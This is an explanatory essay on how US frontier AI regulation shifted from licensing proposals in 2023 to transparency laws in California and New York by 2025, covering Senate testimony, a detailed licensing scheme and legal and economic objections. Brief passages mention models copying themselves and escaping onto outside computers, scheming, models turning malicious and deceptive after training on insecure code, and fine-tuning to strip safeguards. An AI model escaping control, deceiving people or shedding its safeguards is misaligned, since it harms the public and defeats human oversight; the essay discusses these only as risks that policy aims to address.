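# How US frontier AI bills moved from pre-approval to transparency, 2023–2025

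## Licensing frontier models: what was proposed in 2023

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers train it on a vast and varied body of data, and people can use it for tasks as different as writing software and answering medical questions. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the usual example when US lawmakers began to argue about how to regulate these models. During 2023, company leaders and senators proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to get a government licence. By the end of 2025, California and New York had enacted laws that mainly require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Congress had enacted neither kind of requirement.

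The argument for special rules is that a few AI models might cause harms that ordinary software could not. *Certified Safe* (2024), a policy paper that sets out a detailed licensing scheme, lists help with making pathogens, military use by hostile states, large-scale disinformation and loss of human control. Many of these harms were still predictions when the paper appeared. The paper also gives three reasons to doubt that companies will address such risks on their own. Competition rewards developers that test less and release sooner. Developers keep most of the profit from a success, while the public bears most of the damage from a disaster. Finally, a thief who copies a model's weights, the file of numbers that determines how the model behaves, gets for free what the developer spent a fortune to make.

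Developers need to be able to tell whether a law on frontier models covers theirs, so legislators have mostly defined these models by the computing power used to train them. This is measured in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps performed during training, and a compute threshold is the number of operations above which a law applies. The best-known threshold is 10^26 operations, or a hundred million billion billion. President Biden used it in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers of models above the threshold to report to the federal government, and *Certified Safe* adopts the same figure.

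Lennart Heim, whose 2024 paper on compute thresholds the scheme follows, gave four reasons for using training compute as the yardstick: it correlates strongly with risk, developers can measure it easily, outsiders can verify it, and developers can estimate it before any work starts. The advance estimate matters most for a licence, because nobody can be sure what a model can do until it exists. Training runs of this size are also hard to hide. GPT-4 cost around $100 million to train, compared with $600,000 for the most expensive run of 2017.

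A fixed threshold becomes outdated, though. Gopher, the best model of 2021, had 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. By late 2023, Mistral-7B outscored it on a common test of knowledge with 7 billion. A fixed threshold can therefore miss small models that match the large ones it once covered. It can also cover large models that pose no special danger. When *Certified Safe* came out in 2024, its threshold covered no existing models because, according to the paper, no developer had yet trained one with that much compute.

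### Rules before release and rules after harm

In 1937 S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common drug for strep throat, mainly for children. The company's laboratory had cleared the product based on its flavour, appearance and fragrance. About a month later doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths, and an American Medical Association laboratory found that the liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the stock. More than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, and obtain approval, before selling it.

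*Certified Safe* opens with this story because AI developers in 2024 were in roughly the same position as drug makers in 1937, free to choose whether to test their products before release. A rule that acts only after harm places little burden on the makers of safe products and doesn't require officials to predict which products will be dangerous. But it relies on someone tracing the damage to its cause and on a defendant who can pay for it, and neither is likely after an event that kills thousands of people. A rule that acts before release might prevent the event, but it delays every product, including the safe ones, and requires officials who can tell which are safe.

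At a hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, used two examples to illustrate the choice between lawsuits and licensing (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). He said that people can sue the maker of a ladder that doesn't work, but that nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the builders.

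There is a good deal of room between the ladder and the reactor. A legislature can order developers to test their models, or to write a safety plan and keep to it, and can let a prosecutor seek fines from those who disobey even though nobody has yet been hurt. Enforcement of that sort is pre-harm enforcement. It acts early, like a licence, and yet the company still decides for itself whether to release the model. Most of the state bills of 2024 and 2025 fall somewhere in this middle ground, so "before" and "after" are too coarse a pair of labels for comparing them. Four questions serve better, and they can be put to any bill:

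- Who decides whether the model is safe enough? It might be a public agency, an outside auditor, the developer itself or, after the event, a court.
- When does the decision fall? The law can intervene before training, before release, or only once something has gone wrong.
- What happens if the answer is no? Some laws forbid release, some let an official order changes, and some attach no consequence at all.
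- What follows harm? The developer may owe a report, a fine, the withdrawal of its product or compensation to the victims.

A new drug cannot be sold until the FDA approves it, whereas a ladder manufacturer decides for itself whether to sell its product, subject to some industry standards, and the courts deal with the consequences.

### How a licence would work

The drug arrangement is a form of approval regulation, which *Certified Safe* defines as a system in which a company may not market a product, and in some cases may not even develop it, until a regulator has approved it on the basis of experiments that demonstrate its safety. The paper takes its procedure mostly from aviation. When Boeing or Airbus designs a new aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agrees with the company which tests the prototype must pass, watches or repeats some of them, and then issues a certificate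 that allows production of that design. The paper argues that this procedure suits AI because companies in both industries start with a design, spend heavily for months to produce one testable object, test it, put it into service and then monitor it. To make the proposal concrete, the paper describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy.

Before training a model, a developer talks informally to the agency about its plans and then reports how much compute it intends to use. Projects below 10^26 operations normally need no further review, although the agency may call in one that falls just short of that threshold or has an unusual design. Above the threshold, the developer may not begin training without a Training Authorization. The application contains a full specification of the model and the training data, a timetable with a count of operations, forecasts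 of the model's capabilities at set points during training, a description of the safety measures, and evidence that the data centres are secure against theft. A board of independent machine-learning experts and senior agency officials reviews the application and can ask for more information.

The paper proposes requiring authorization before training because a finished model can be stolen, or used inside the company, before it is released. An agency that reviewed models only at release would be too late to prevent either. The paper concedes that a first version of the system might cover only release, with authorization for training added later, once models become more tempting to steal.

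The application depends mostly on its forecasts. Engineers can save a model at intermediate stages, known as checkpoints, and test each one. They can also roughly predict performance in advance from scaling laws, empirical formulas that relate a model's performance to the compute and data that go into it. The developer states a range for each checkpoint and has to defend its reasoning. It pays for unnecessary precautions if its forecast is too high and risks a halt if its forecast is too low, so it has some reason to be honest and to get better at predicting.

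Training then runs for several months. During that time, inspectors check that the developer is keeping to its safety and security measures, and the board compares each checkpoint with the forecast. If a model does unexpectedly well, the developer revises its estimates and, if necessary, tightens security. In an extreme case, the board can stop the run. The paper's example is a model that matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and is still improving fast. To save time, the paper has the agency and the developer draw up the examination while training is under way. The agency leads on the Certification Basis, a list of requirements that the model must meet, and the developer leads on a plan of experiments to show that it meets them. The FDA's clinical trials, by comparison, take years, with a review of up to 30 days before each phase.

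Regulators developed aviation's safety requirements over decades. Federal rules specify, for instance, that a twin-engined airliner must have an available climb gradient of at least 1.2 per cent from 400 feet above the takeoff surface. The FAA added 32 special conditions to the standard code for the Airbus A380 because the aircraft was so unusual. Nothing comparable exists for AI. *Certified Safe* asks that each requirement be demonstrable and as specific as possible, and that the full list cover everything that could go seriously wrong. It gives one sample requirement, a low rate of harmful answers on a test for social bias, but not the list itself, which it says would probably be longer than the paper. This is the weakest part of the design, because a licence is about as reliable as the tests behind it, and in 2024 nobody had a reliable test for the risks that motivate the proposal, such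 as loss of control.

The decision comes after training. The developer runs the agreed experiments, using techniques that elicit the model's worst behaviour, and uses the results to argue that the model meets each requirement. The agency gets full access to the model's internals. It repeats a sample of the experiments without disclosing which ones, which makes fraud riskier, and can also run its own tests.

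If the board does not approve a model, it can ask for more evidence or conclude that the model in its present form cannot meet a requirement. In the second case, the developer can change the model, which means repeating a large share of the tests, or narrow the planned use so that the requirement no longer applies. A model for trusted employees only, for example, would face fewer rules about bias than one open to the public. A refusal would therefore often apply only to the model's present form or planned use, but the developer may not release the model until the board is satisfied.

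If the agency approves a model, it issues a deployment card that describes the permitted uses, and any other use is illegal. The card may also require outside monitoring, shutdown procedures or guarded data centres. A second document sets out the developer's obligations while the model is in service, chiefly to test it repeatedly against the newest methods of getting more out of a model, report incidents and near misses, and give inspectors access.

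Withdrawal is the last step. The agency can fine the developer, suspend the certificate or revoke it, much as the FAA grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX aircraft in early 2024. *Certified Safe* concludes that a regulator that can force a recall controls release anyway, and so is an approval regulator "in all but name". That seems to go too far. With a power of recall alone, a company may release its model and the agency has to find a reason to act, whereas under a licence the company has to persuade the agency first, and cannot release the model if the agency does nothing. Who carries the burden matters a good deal when evidence is scarce on both sides.

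The scheme does little to address the fourth question, what happens after harm occurs. Incidents are recorded in a central database, and a developer may lose its certificate because of them. Victims have only the remedies available under ordinary negligence law.

### Who asked for a licence

The idea is older than ChatGPT. Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, published an article called "An FDA for Algorithms" in 2017, and in 2019 Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Wired* for trials of AI systems modeled on drug trials. In 2023, people of greater standing asked for it, and they did so in Congress.

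The first proposal came from Jason Matheny, president of RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the American military. On 19 April 2023, at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on military uses of AI, he told senators, "We need a licensing regime," as quoted in *Certified Safe*. He wanted guarantees of security before anyone deployed a model. The same concern with security is why the 2024 scheme starts before training.

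The request that drew the attention came four weeks later from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, at the Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing where Graham talked about ladders. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) described OpenAI as founded on the belief that safe AI "offers tremendous possibilities for humanity". In his spoken testimony, he suggested that the government "might consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, a commentary in Understanding AI, described licensing as the centrepiece of his testimony and reported that the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, praised him afterwards as "night and day compared to other CEOs".

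Altman became more specific when Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness to name two or three reforms they would make. According to the U.S. Senate record, he wanted a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He wanted safety standards with tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. He also wanted independent experts, not just the company or the agency, to audit compliance. When Graham suggested that the power to revoke a licence could put a company out of business, Altman replied that an agency clearly ought to have that power.

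He was vaguer on the fourth question, about harm. He agreed that companies should bear clear responsibility and claimed no protection under Section 230, the law that shields internet companies from suits over what their users post. But when Graham asked whether a person harmed by ChatGPT could sue OpenAI today, he said the matter was beyond his legal expertise.

Altman's proposal, the most famous call for a licence in 2023, set the threshold by what a model can do and gave no figure for compute. A capability threshold targets the danger directly, but it is an awkward trigger for a licence to develop, since the developer would have to know the model's abilities before building it. The 2024 scheme solves this problem by using compute to decide who must apply and forecasts of capability for everything after that. Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii told Altman she could not imagine a licensing scheme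 able to regulate something so vast. He answered that the licence was not meant for "what these models are capable of today", so it would not have been required for any product then on sale. It was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's, which he said might take a long time.

Of the other two witnesses, one wanted stricter oversight than he did and the other wanted lighter oversight. The stricter was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University. He wanted review "like we use with the FDA" before any widespread release, and a monitoring agency that could recall products. Developers would have to present a safety case, an argument with evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms, to qualified outside scientists. He thought anything a company planned to release to 100 million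 people should be reviewed, a test under which ChatGPT would probably have needed approval.

Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency. IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, strictest for the highest-risk uses, and thought existing regulators could apply them if Congress gave them the resources. When pressed on whether anyone should need a licence to make these tools, she conceded that some tools potentially should require one. She also said IBM had long favoured making legal protection conditional on reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law. That standard became central to the debate in California a year later.

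Senators were more receptive than the IBM testimony might suggest. The law firm Pillsbury listed the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Graham among the supporters of a federal AI agency at the hearing. Kennedy was unsure whether he agreed with FDA-style review. Voicing support at a hearing did not commit senators to passing legislation, and the news outlet Cheddar reported at the time that there was no immediate sign of Congress writing sweeping new rules.

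In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which described what they called the unexpected capabilities problem, in which dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, so its developer may not know about them until late. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that a regulator could see what developers were doing, and some means of making companies comply. Licensing was only one option for enforcement, alongside giving a supervisory authority power to punish breaches, though the paper is often remembered as a call for licensing. They also expected that small companies might need subsidies to bear the cost.

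In September, Senators Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of Missouri, the Democratic chairman and senior Republican of the subcommittee that had heard Altman, published a "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act". It proposed an independent oversight body that would license developers. According to the passage quoted in *Certified Safe*, a company would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and the reporting of adverse incidents to get and keep a licence. The body could audit applicants, and it would keep a public database of cases in which a system had failed or caused harm. Under the framework's heading on legal accountability, people harmed by AI could sue the companies. Of the 2023 proposals, the framework comes closest to answering all four questions.

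The 2023 licensing proposals were still outlines, made in testimony by Matheny, Altman and Marcus, a paper by Anderljung and his colleagues, and a list of principles published by the two senators. None was bill text, so nobody had to specify, as a licensing statute must, how long the agency may take, what standard of proof the applicant must meet, where a refused applicant can appeal, or whether an application is approved if the agency does not respond. The drug laws show how much such clauses matter. The 1938 act gave the FDA only 60 days to turn a drug down and no power to run or verify trials of whether it worked. Congress extended the period to 180 days and began requiring trials of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide, a drug sold mostly abroad, had caused birth defects.

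In New York's 2023–24 legislative session, Assembly Bill A8195, the "Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act", provided for the registration and licensing of high-risk advanced AI systems, but it never became law. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill for Congress with a permit system, though a model bill is only a suggestion to legislators. *Certified Safe*, from the same year, sets out more procedure than any of the proposals put to Congress in 2023 but is not written as law.

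### Federal proposals and state laws

The best-known licensing proposals of 2023 went to Congress, whereas California and New York enacted the two disclosure laws of 2025. The same people may have retreated from licensing to disclosure, or there may have been separate federal and state efforts, of which only the state effort produced statutes.

The federal effort produced little. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary promises to the White House, including a promise to test models before release. Apart from these, the main result was the executive order of October 2023, which called for reports from developers of very large models but did not require them to wait for permission. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Altman had also changed his emphasis. Fortune (2025) described his Senate appearance in May 2025 as "worlds away" from 2023; he now asked for "sensible regulation"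 that "does not slow us down".

The state effort that led to the laws of 2025 began in California in February 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to certify the safety of their own models but did not propose a state licence. *Certified Safe* argues that an approval regulator with the power of recall is unlikely to be effective state by state, and that federal legislation is therefore necessary. The paper does not explain why, but a developer can train its model in another state and reach customers anywhere over the internet. A state can still penalise a company that does business there, and could in principle forbid release to its own residents, but it cannot easily supervise training in another state.

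California legislators made considerable concessions on SB 1047, but the bill started from self-certification rather than a licence. New York's licensing bill was separate from the RAISE Act, the frontier-model law the state enacted in 2025. The licensing requirement in Altman's testimony was therefore never part of SB 1047 or the RAISE Act, so it is not the starting point from which the final laws were weakened.

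The licensing proposal and the state bills overlap. Under Blumenthal and Hawley's proposal, a company would in effect have received a licence in return for running a risk-management programme, carrying out tests, reporting incidents and allowing audits. Each of these duties can be imposed without a licence, and each appeared in some version of the state bills. So did the figure of 10^26 operations, which the states took from the executive order. Whether there was a "retreat" on these duties can be checked by comparing early and later texts to see if each obligation survived, weakened or disappeared. On licensing itself, the people who changed their position were mainly those who had asked Congress for it, and by 2025 Altman was the clearest example.

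## The objections: prior restraint, lost innovation and capture by large firms

Critics responded within weeks to Altman's call for a licence. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay against AI regulation on 6 June 2023. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan criticised licensing directly four days later, and Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, did so in July. Lawyers and policy groups followed later. The critics have made five independent arguments: that licensing a model amounts to censorship, that it stops people building useful products, that it rules out open publication, that it protects the firms that asked for it, and that nobody could enforce it. Some of them also apply to laws that require no licence, which is the form the state bills took.

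### Licensing as censorship

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech. American courts are more suspicious of a prior restraint, a government bar on speech before anyone has spoken, than of punishment afterwards. Applied to AI, the argument has three premises:

- Code and model weights are speech.
- A law that makes speakers get official permission in advance is presumptively invalid.
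- A licence for frontier models is a law of that kind.

Case law supports the rule about advance permission far more firmly than the claim about weights. In 1931 the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Near v. Minnesota*, struck down a state law that let judges close a newspaper as a public nuisance. Officials had used it against a paper that filled nine issues mostly with charges against public officers. To publish such charges again, the owner would have had to convince a judge that they were true and his motives good, which the Court called "of the essence of censorship". The Court relied on the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that a free man may print what he pleases but must take the consequences. Minnesota could still use its libel laws. The Court also allowed exceptions, such as letting a government at war stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships.

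The closer precedent for a licence is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required exhibitors to submit every film to a board of censors. A Baltimore exhibitor showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it, and a court convicted him even though the state conceded that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, writing that any system of prior restraint bears "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity".

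The Court still allowed states to require films to be submitted for a licence before showing. The censor must prove that a film falls outside the First Amendment and must either grant the licence or go to court within a short fixed period, and the courts must then decide promptly. Maryland's law set no deadline for the board and left the exhibitor to bring the lawsuit. In the one reported case with dates, the first court ruling took four months and final vindication took six. Two justices would have barred film censorship even with prompt review. The Court also let the exhibitor challenge the whole scheme although he had never applied for a licence, and an AI developer could presumably do the same.

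A licence like the one described in *Certified Safe* would fail these conditions if they applied, because the developer would bear the burden of proof and the agency could block a release by doing nothing.

Mark and Scher, who favour strong controls on dangerous AI, are more hopeful in *Governing AI R&D* (2025). They think courts would probably uphold a licence as an administrative prior restraint, because an approval process has clear standards and a route to appeal. But they list the government's duty to justify a denial as a safeguard, while describing approval regulation as requiring companies to demonstrate safety, and they do not reconcile the two. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supervised the project, describes it on its page for *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) as "a starting point for future work" outside the team's expertise.

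A licence might not have to meet the conditions, because courts do not require them for content-neutral rules, which regulate the time, place or manner of speech whatever its message. Mark and Scher hope that courts would treat safety tests as content-neutral, since the tests are meant to detect dangerous conduct such as scheming. They admit that this is difficult because a language model acts mostly by producing text, so a test for bioweapon instructions is a test of what the text says. A content-based rule has to pass strict scrutiny, meaning the government must show that it has a compelling interest and that the rule is narrowly tailored to it.

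A few laws do pass. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups even training in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States. Mark and Scher think a court would more readily accept the AI-assisted spread of biological weapons as a comparable danger than loss of control, which some judges may find too abstract.

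### Whether weights are speech

The prior restraint objection assumes that a model is speech. The usual authority is the litigation over Snuffle, an encryption program by Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley. Export rules on encryption required him to get permission to publish, and he sued after the State Department refused it for both his source code and the academic paper describing his method. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a federal judge ruled in August 1997 that the regulations were an unconstitutional prior restraint, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, affirmed the ruling on 6 May 1999. The Ninth Circuit found that the rules "operate as a prepublication licensing scheme", and critics of a model licence would like a court to make the same finding about it.

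Bernstein's victory lost its force as precedent on 30 September 1999, when the Ninth Circuit ordered a rehearing before a larger bench and withdrew the panel's opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government settled before the rehearing and let Bernstein post his work. Other courts have still used the panel's reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly expressive, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did.

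Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the ruling in Bernstein's case was much narrower than "code is speech", the slogan critics often reduce it to. The panel protected source code because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another, as mathematicians use equations, and it declined to rule on object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. Weights resemble object code. Unlike a short Python script, which a programmer can read and understand, they are billions of numbers that nobody can interpret without running the model or analysing it by computer. Rozenshtein also borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of a padlock, which is not speech even though handing it to someone is the best way to explain how it works.

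*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) takes the opposite view. It argues that a language model's weights are data encoding a huge body of speech, and that people choose what to include and how much each part counts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated the curation of other people's posts as expression even when algorithms do it. Paradis asks at what point encoding speech strips it of protection, since people can't read a model's weights directly but can't read the grooves of a CD-ROM either. The paper adds that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer quite differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts, so each would carry its makers' point of view.

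The CD-ROM comparison is weaker than it looks because a disc reproduces sentences that someone put on it, whereas a model produces new ones. Paradis concedes that models do not generally convey discrete ideas as a sentence does. The curation argument is harder to dismiss, though it would strongly protect developers who deliberately shape a model's outlook and perhaps give less protection to those who train on most of the internet. Even those who think part of an AI system is speech disagree about which part. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the training algorithms but not the weights, while Paradis thinks it protects the weights more than the algorithms.

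Another argument for the same result rests on the rights of the people who use a model. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, writes that restrictions on AI might raise serious free-speech issues when they affect human speakers or listeners. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) extends the point to outputs in general and criticises an early ruling in which a judge was not convinced that "words strung together by an LLM are speech". Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that outputs are not protected and that treating them as speech would threaten the safety laws he considers necessary.

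### Two developers

If an agency refuses to let a developer publish the weights of a finished model, and Rozenshtein is right, the refusal restricts a machine component. The developer can still publish its research paper and source code, which are speech, and the public can still use the model through the company's servers. If Paradis is right, the agency must satisfy strict scrutiny, though *Holder* and *Corley* leave it some room. The agency would have a fair chance if its refusal were narrow and based on test results, such as evidence that the model gives working help with a pathogen, but not if it rested on a general fear of what the model might become. The latter would be especially hard to defend if the court classed it as a classic prior restraint, because the government would then have to show that publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

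Courts have rarely found that standard met. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article that purported to explain the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court reviewed the order.

The presumption against licensing does not apply if the law lets the developer decide whether to release a model and fines it afterwards for an unreasonable release, because the developer does not need permission. In *Near*, the Court relied on Blackstone's formula, which expressly allows for consequences after publication. The Court also quoted the warning that punishing people for harmless publications would make a mockery of press freedom, so a developer could still argue that the fine punishes protected speech, but this would be harder than challenging a licensing requirement.

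A law that only requires a developer to publish a safety report restrains nothing, so the prior restraint doctrine of *Near* and *Freedman* does not apply. It does compel speech, which courts review under a separate doctrine. Courts have long let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts, such as the terms of a lawyer's fee, but they look harder at laws that make a company state an opinion. Coleman (2026), in slides for a Kentucky legislative committee, says that courts often strike down disclosure requirements that are subjective, editorial or too burdensome, and cites *NetChoice v. Bonta*. In that case, the Ninth Circuit objected in 2024 to a California law that made websites report on the risk of exposing children to harmful material, because the companies had to pass judgement on content.

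A safety report can contain both facts and opinions. "We ran these tests and obtained these results" is a statement of fact, as is a report that someone has stolen the weights. "The remaining risk of catastrophe is acceptable" is an opinion, and a company might object to having to give one. A law that requires a developer to publish its own plan, in its own terms, is easier to defend than one that dictates the conclusions.

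One court has now ruled on a similar question. The AI company xAI challenged a California statute that requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reports that Judge Jesus Bernal found in March 2026 that the law probably did not violate the First Amendment. This was a trial court ruling, and a summary of datasets is more plainly factual than an assessment of catastrophic risk.

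### Products that nobody builds

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, set out the economic objection in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*. Permissionless innovation is the principle that new technology should be allowed by default and that governments should deal with problems as they appear. The opposite approach, the precautionary principle, requires inventors to show first that their inventions will do no harm.

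Thierer argues that nobody can predict the best uses of a new technology, because people find them by trying things. Requiring proof of safety in advance prevents many of those trials, and the losses go unnoticed because a product that never existed has no customers to complain. The harms of existing products are visible, and lawsuits, consumer protection and competition can correct most of them later. He concludes that policies designed around the worst case tend to prevent the best outcomes.

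The usual reply concedes most of this but disputes that later correction is good enough, because some harms cannot be undone. Mark and Scher point out that Congress has normally waited for a disaster before acting. The government created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act on banks after unemployment had peaked at 10 per cent. They write that with AI that escapes control, "a reactive response may be too late". But aviation and banking did recover, so their examples also support later correction. The reply therefore depends on the further claim that an AI disaster would be different in kind, and in 2023 the evidence for that consisted mostly of forecasts.

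Drug laws offer a better test because they allow comparisons between countries. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, rejected the application to sell thalidomide in the United States. *Certified Safe* attributes 17 abnormal births in the country to the drug, while thousands occurred abroad. Advance review prevented a harm that no later lawsuit could have repaired. A follower of Thierer would answer that the FDA has also delayed good drugs, and that no comparable count includes the patients who died waiting for them. Both points are true, and the balance between them depends on how often reviewers are right. They are more likely to be wrong without an equivalent of the FDA's clinical trials.

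Thierer's default allows for regulation when someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. Matheny and other supporters of a licence believed they had such a case. The disagreement is largely about who should bear the burden of proof while the evidence is thin. Licensing only a few models a year would lighten the burden on everyone else and restrict far less experimentation than licensing all software.

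### Models that anyone can change

The developer of an open model, or more exactly an open-weight model, publishes the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Howard's essay of July 2023, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, is the best-known statement of why licensing and openness conflict. He compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because whether it does harm depends on how people use it, which its maker cannot know in advance. Once the weights are public, any user can fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further on new examples, to remove its safeguards or teach it something new. If a law makes the developer guarantee the safety of every later version, the developer can comply only by keeping the weights private. The law then in effect bans open models, even if no legislator voted for a ban.

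Later research strengthened his point about prediction. Mark and Scher cite experiments from 2025 in which researchers trained language models to write insecure code and found that some became malicious and deceptive on unrelated subjects. A developer could hardly foresee every such effect when someone else trains its model, even if that person means no harm.

One reply is that developers should take care before release because they cannot control later versions, and they are the last party that can decide against release. They can remove the safeguards in the laboratory and measure what the model can then do. Such tests cannot cover everything, but they address the most obvious modifications, and the law need not require more. A bill can also limit duties to what developers control. When a California Assembly committee reviewed SB 1047 in June 2024, its staff stressed that the duty to be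 able to shut a model down covered only models the developers themselves control (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024)). Developers would therefore not need a remote kill switch in everyone's copy, but this leaves open who is responsible for those copies.

Howard's second concern was power. He argued that if only a few licensed companies hold the full models, they can do things that the public, limited to a restricted product, cannot do or even check. Other defenders of open models point to more ordinary benefits. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that open models increase competition, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) infers their benefits from the long record of open-source software. Rozenshtein also supports open models but denies that the Constitution protects their weights, so the policy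 case for them may succeed even if the free-speech argument fails.

Publishing a model is still irreversible, whatever its benefits. An agency can ground an aircraft, and a company can switch off a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The benefits plainly outweigh this drawback for models with modest abilities. The dispute is about models that are very new or do not yet exist, and Howard's comparison with a pen becomes less helpful as models become more capable.

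### Who gains from a licence

Andreessen's essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, compared the demand for regulation to the campaign for Prohibition. Baptists wanted a ban on alcohol because they believed it was harmful, and bootleggers wanted one because it made them rich. In AI, he argued, the sincere campaigners are the Baptists, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from a government-approved cartel that protected them from start-ups and open models. As evidence he cited the Dodd-Frank Act, which reformers wanted in order to deal with banks that were too big to fail. Those same banks, he wrote, are now much bigger. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, was blunter in October 2023, when he told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source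 models.

Reason (2023) explains how pre-approval favors large firms, without discussing their motives. An application costs a small firm about as much as a large one, so it is a greater burden on the small firm. Large firms also have staff who deal with the agency every week and can influence the requirements, and the agency comes to depend on them for expertise. This is regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the industry it is supposed to control.

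Supporters answer that the compute threshold exempts small start-ups, and that a firm spending $100 million on a training run can afford to apply for a licence. *Certified Safe* adds that training is so expensive that few companies can reach dangerous capabilities, so this concentration would exist with or without a licence. This answer works well for small developers but poorly for mid-sized challengers, which would face licensing just as they become serious rivals. Large firms could also still influence the standards. Mark and Scher suggest that regulators could model their safety tests on the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, because a court would see tests based on industry practice as narrowly tailored. That would help the licence in court, but it would also confirm critics' fear that incumbents would set the tests they have to pass.

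The argument about motives is weaker than the argument about costs, because a company may want a sound rule for selfish reasons. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups and Ng's business interests lie in applications of AI, so neither was disinterested. Altman had stopped pressing for a licence by 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he saw it mainly as a way to keep out competitors, although he may have concluded that complying with it would be expensive.

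### Whether a licence could work

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, also worried that concentration would make AI less safe, because a flaw in one dominant model would appear in thousands of products at once. Their main objection was practical. Malicious developers will not apply for a licence, so the government would have to find them by watching data centres for large training runs. But training gets cheaper every year, and the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. As costs fall, the government would have to watch ever smaller runs in ever more countries, until there are too many developers to police. Licensing would gain "a few years of time" at most.

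Their example was Falcon, one of the most capable open models of the day, which they estimated could be trained for less than $1 million. Their footnote assumes 384 chips running for 60 days, at between $1.44 and $4.10 an hour for each chip. That comes to between roughly $800,000 and $2.3 million, so the estimate holds only near the low end of the price range. Even $2.3 million is a small fraction of the $100 million that GPT-4 cost, but Falcon was less capable than GPT-4. A better comparison would track how quickly the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls. If costs fell at the pace seen in image classifiers, a $100 million model would cost about $2.3 million after seven years. If they fell fourfold every year, which is nearer to the pace of algorithmic progress that *Certified Safe* reports, it would cost $1.6 million after three years.

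A delay of a few years is therefore a fair estimate. Kapoor and Narayanan think that delay matters little compared with the extraordinary surveillance powers that enforcement would require. A supporter of licensing would say that it gives defenders time to study a dangerous ability while only a handful of companies have it. That is plausible for problems with a known remedy, such as software flaws that can be patched, but less so for problems without one.

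The complaints about enforcement and concentration are also in tension, because a licence that anyone can evade cannot protect incumbents well. Both can be true only if honest competitors comply and dishonest ones don't. That is possible, and it would be the worst outcome for everyone except the firms that evade the licence.

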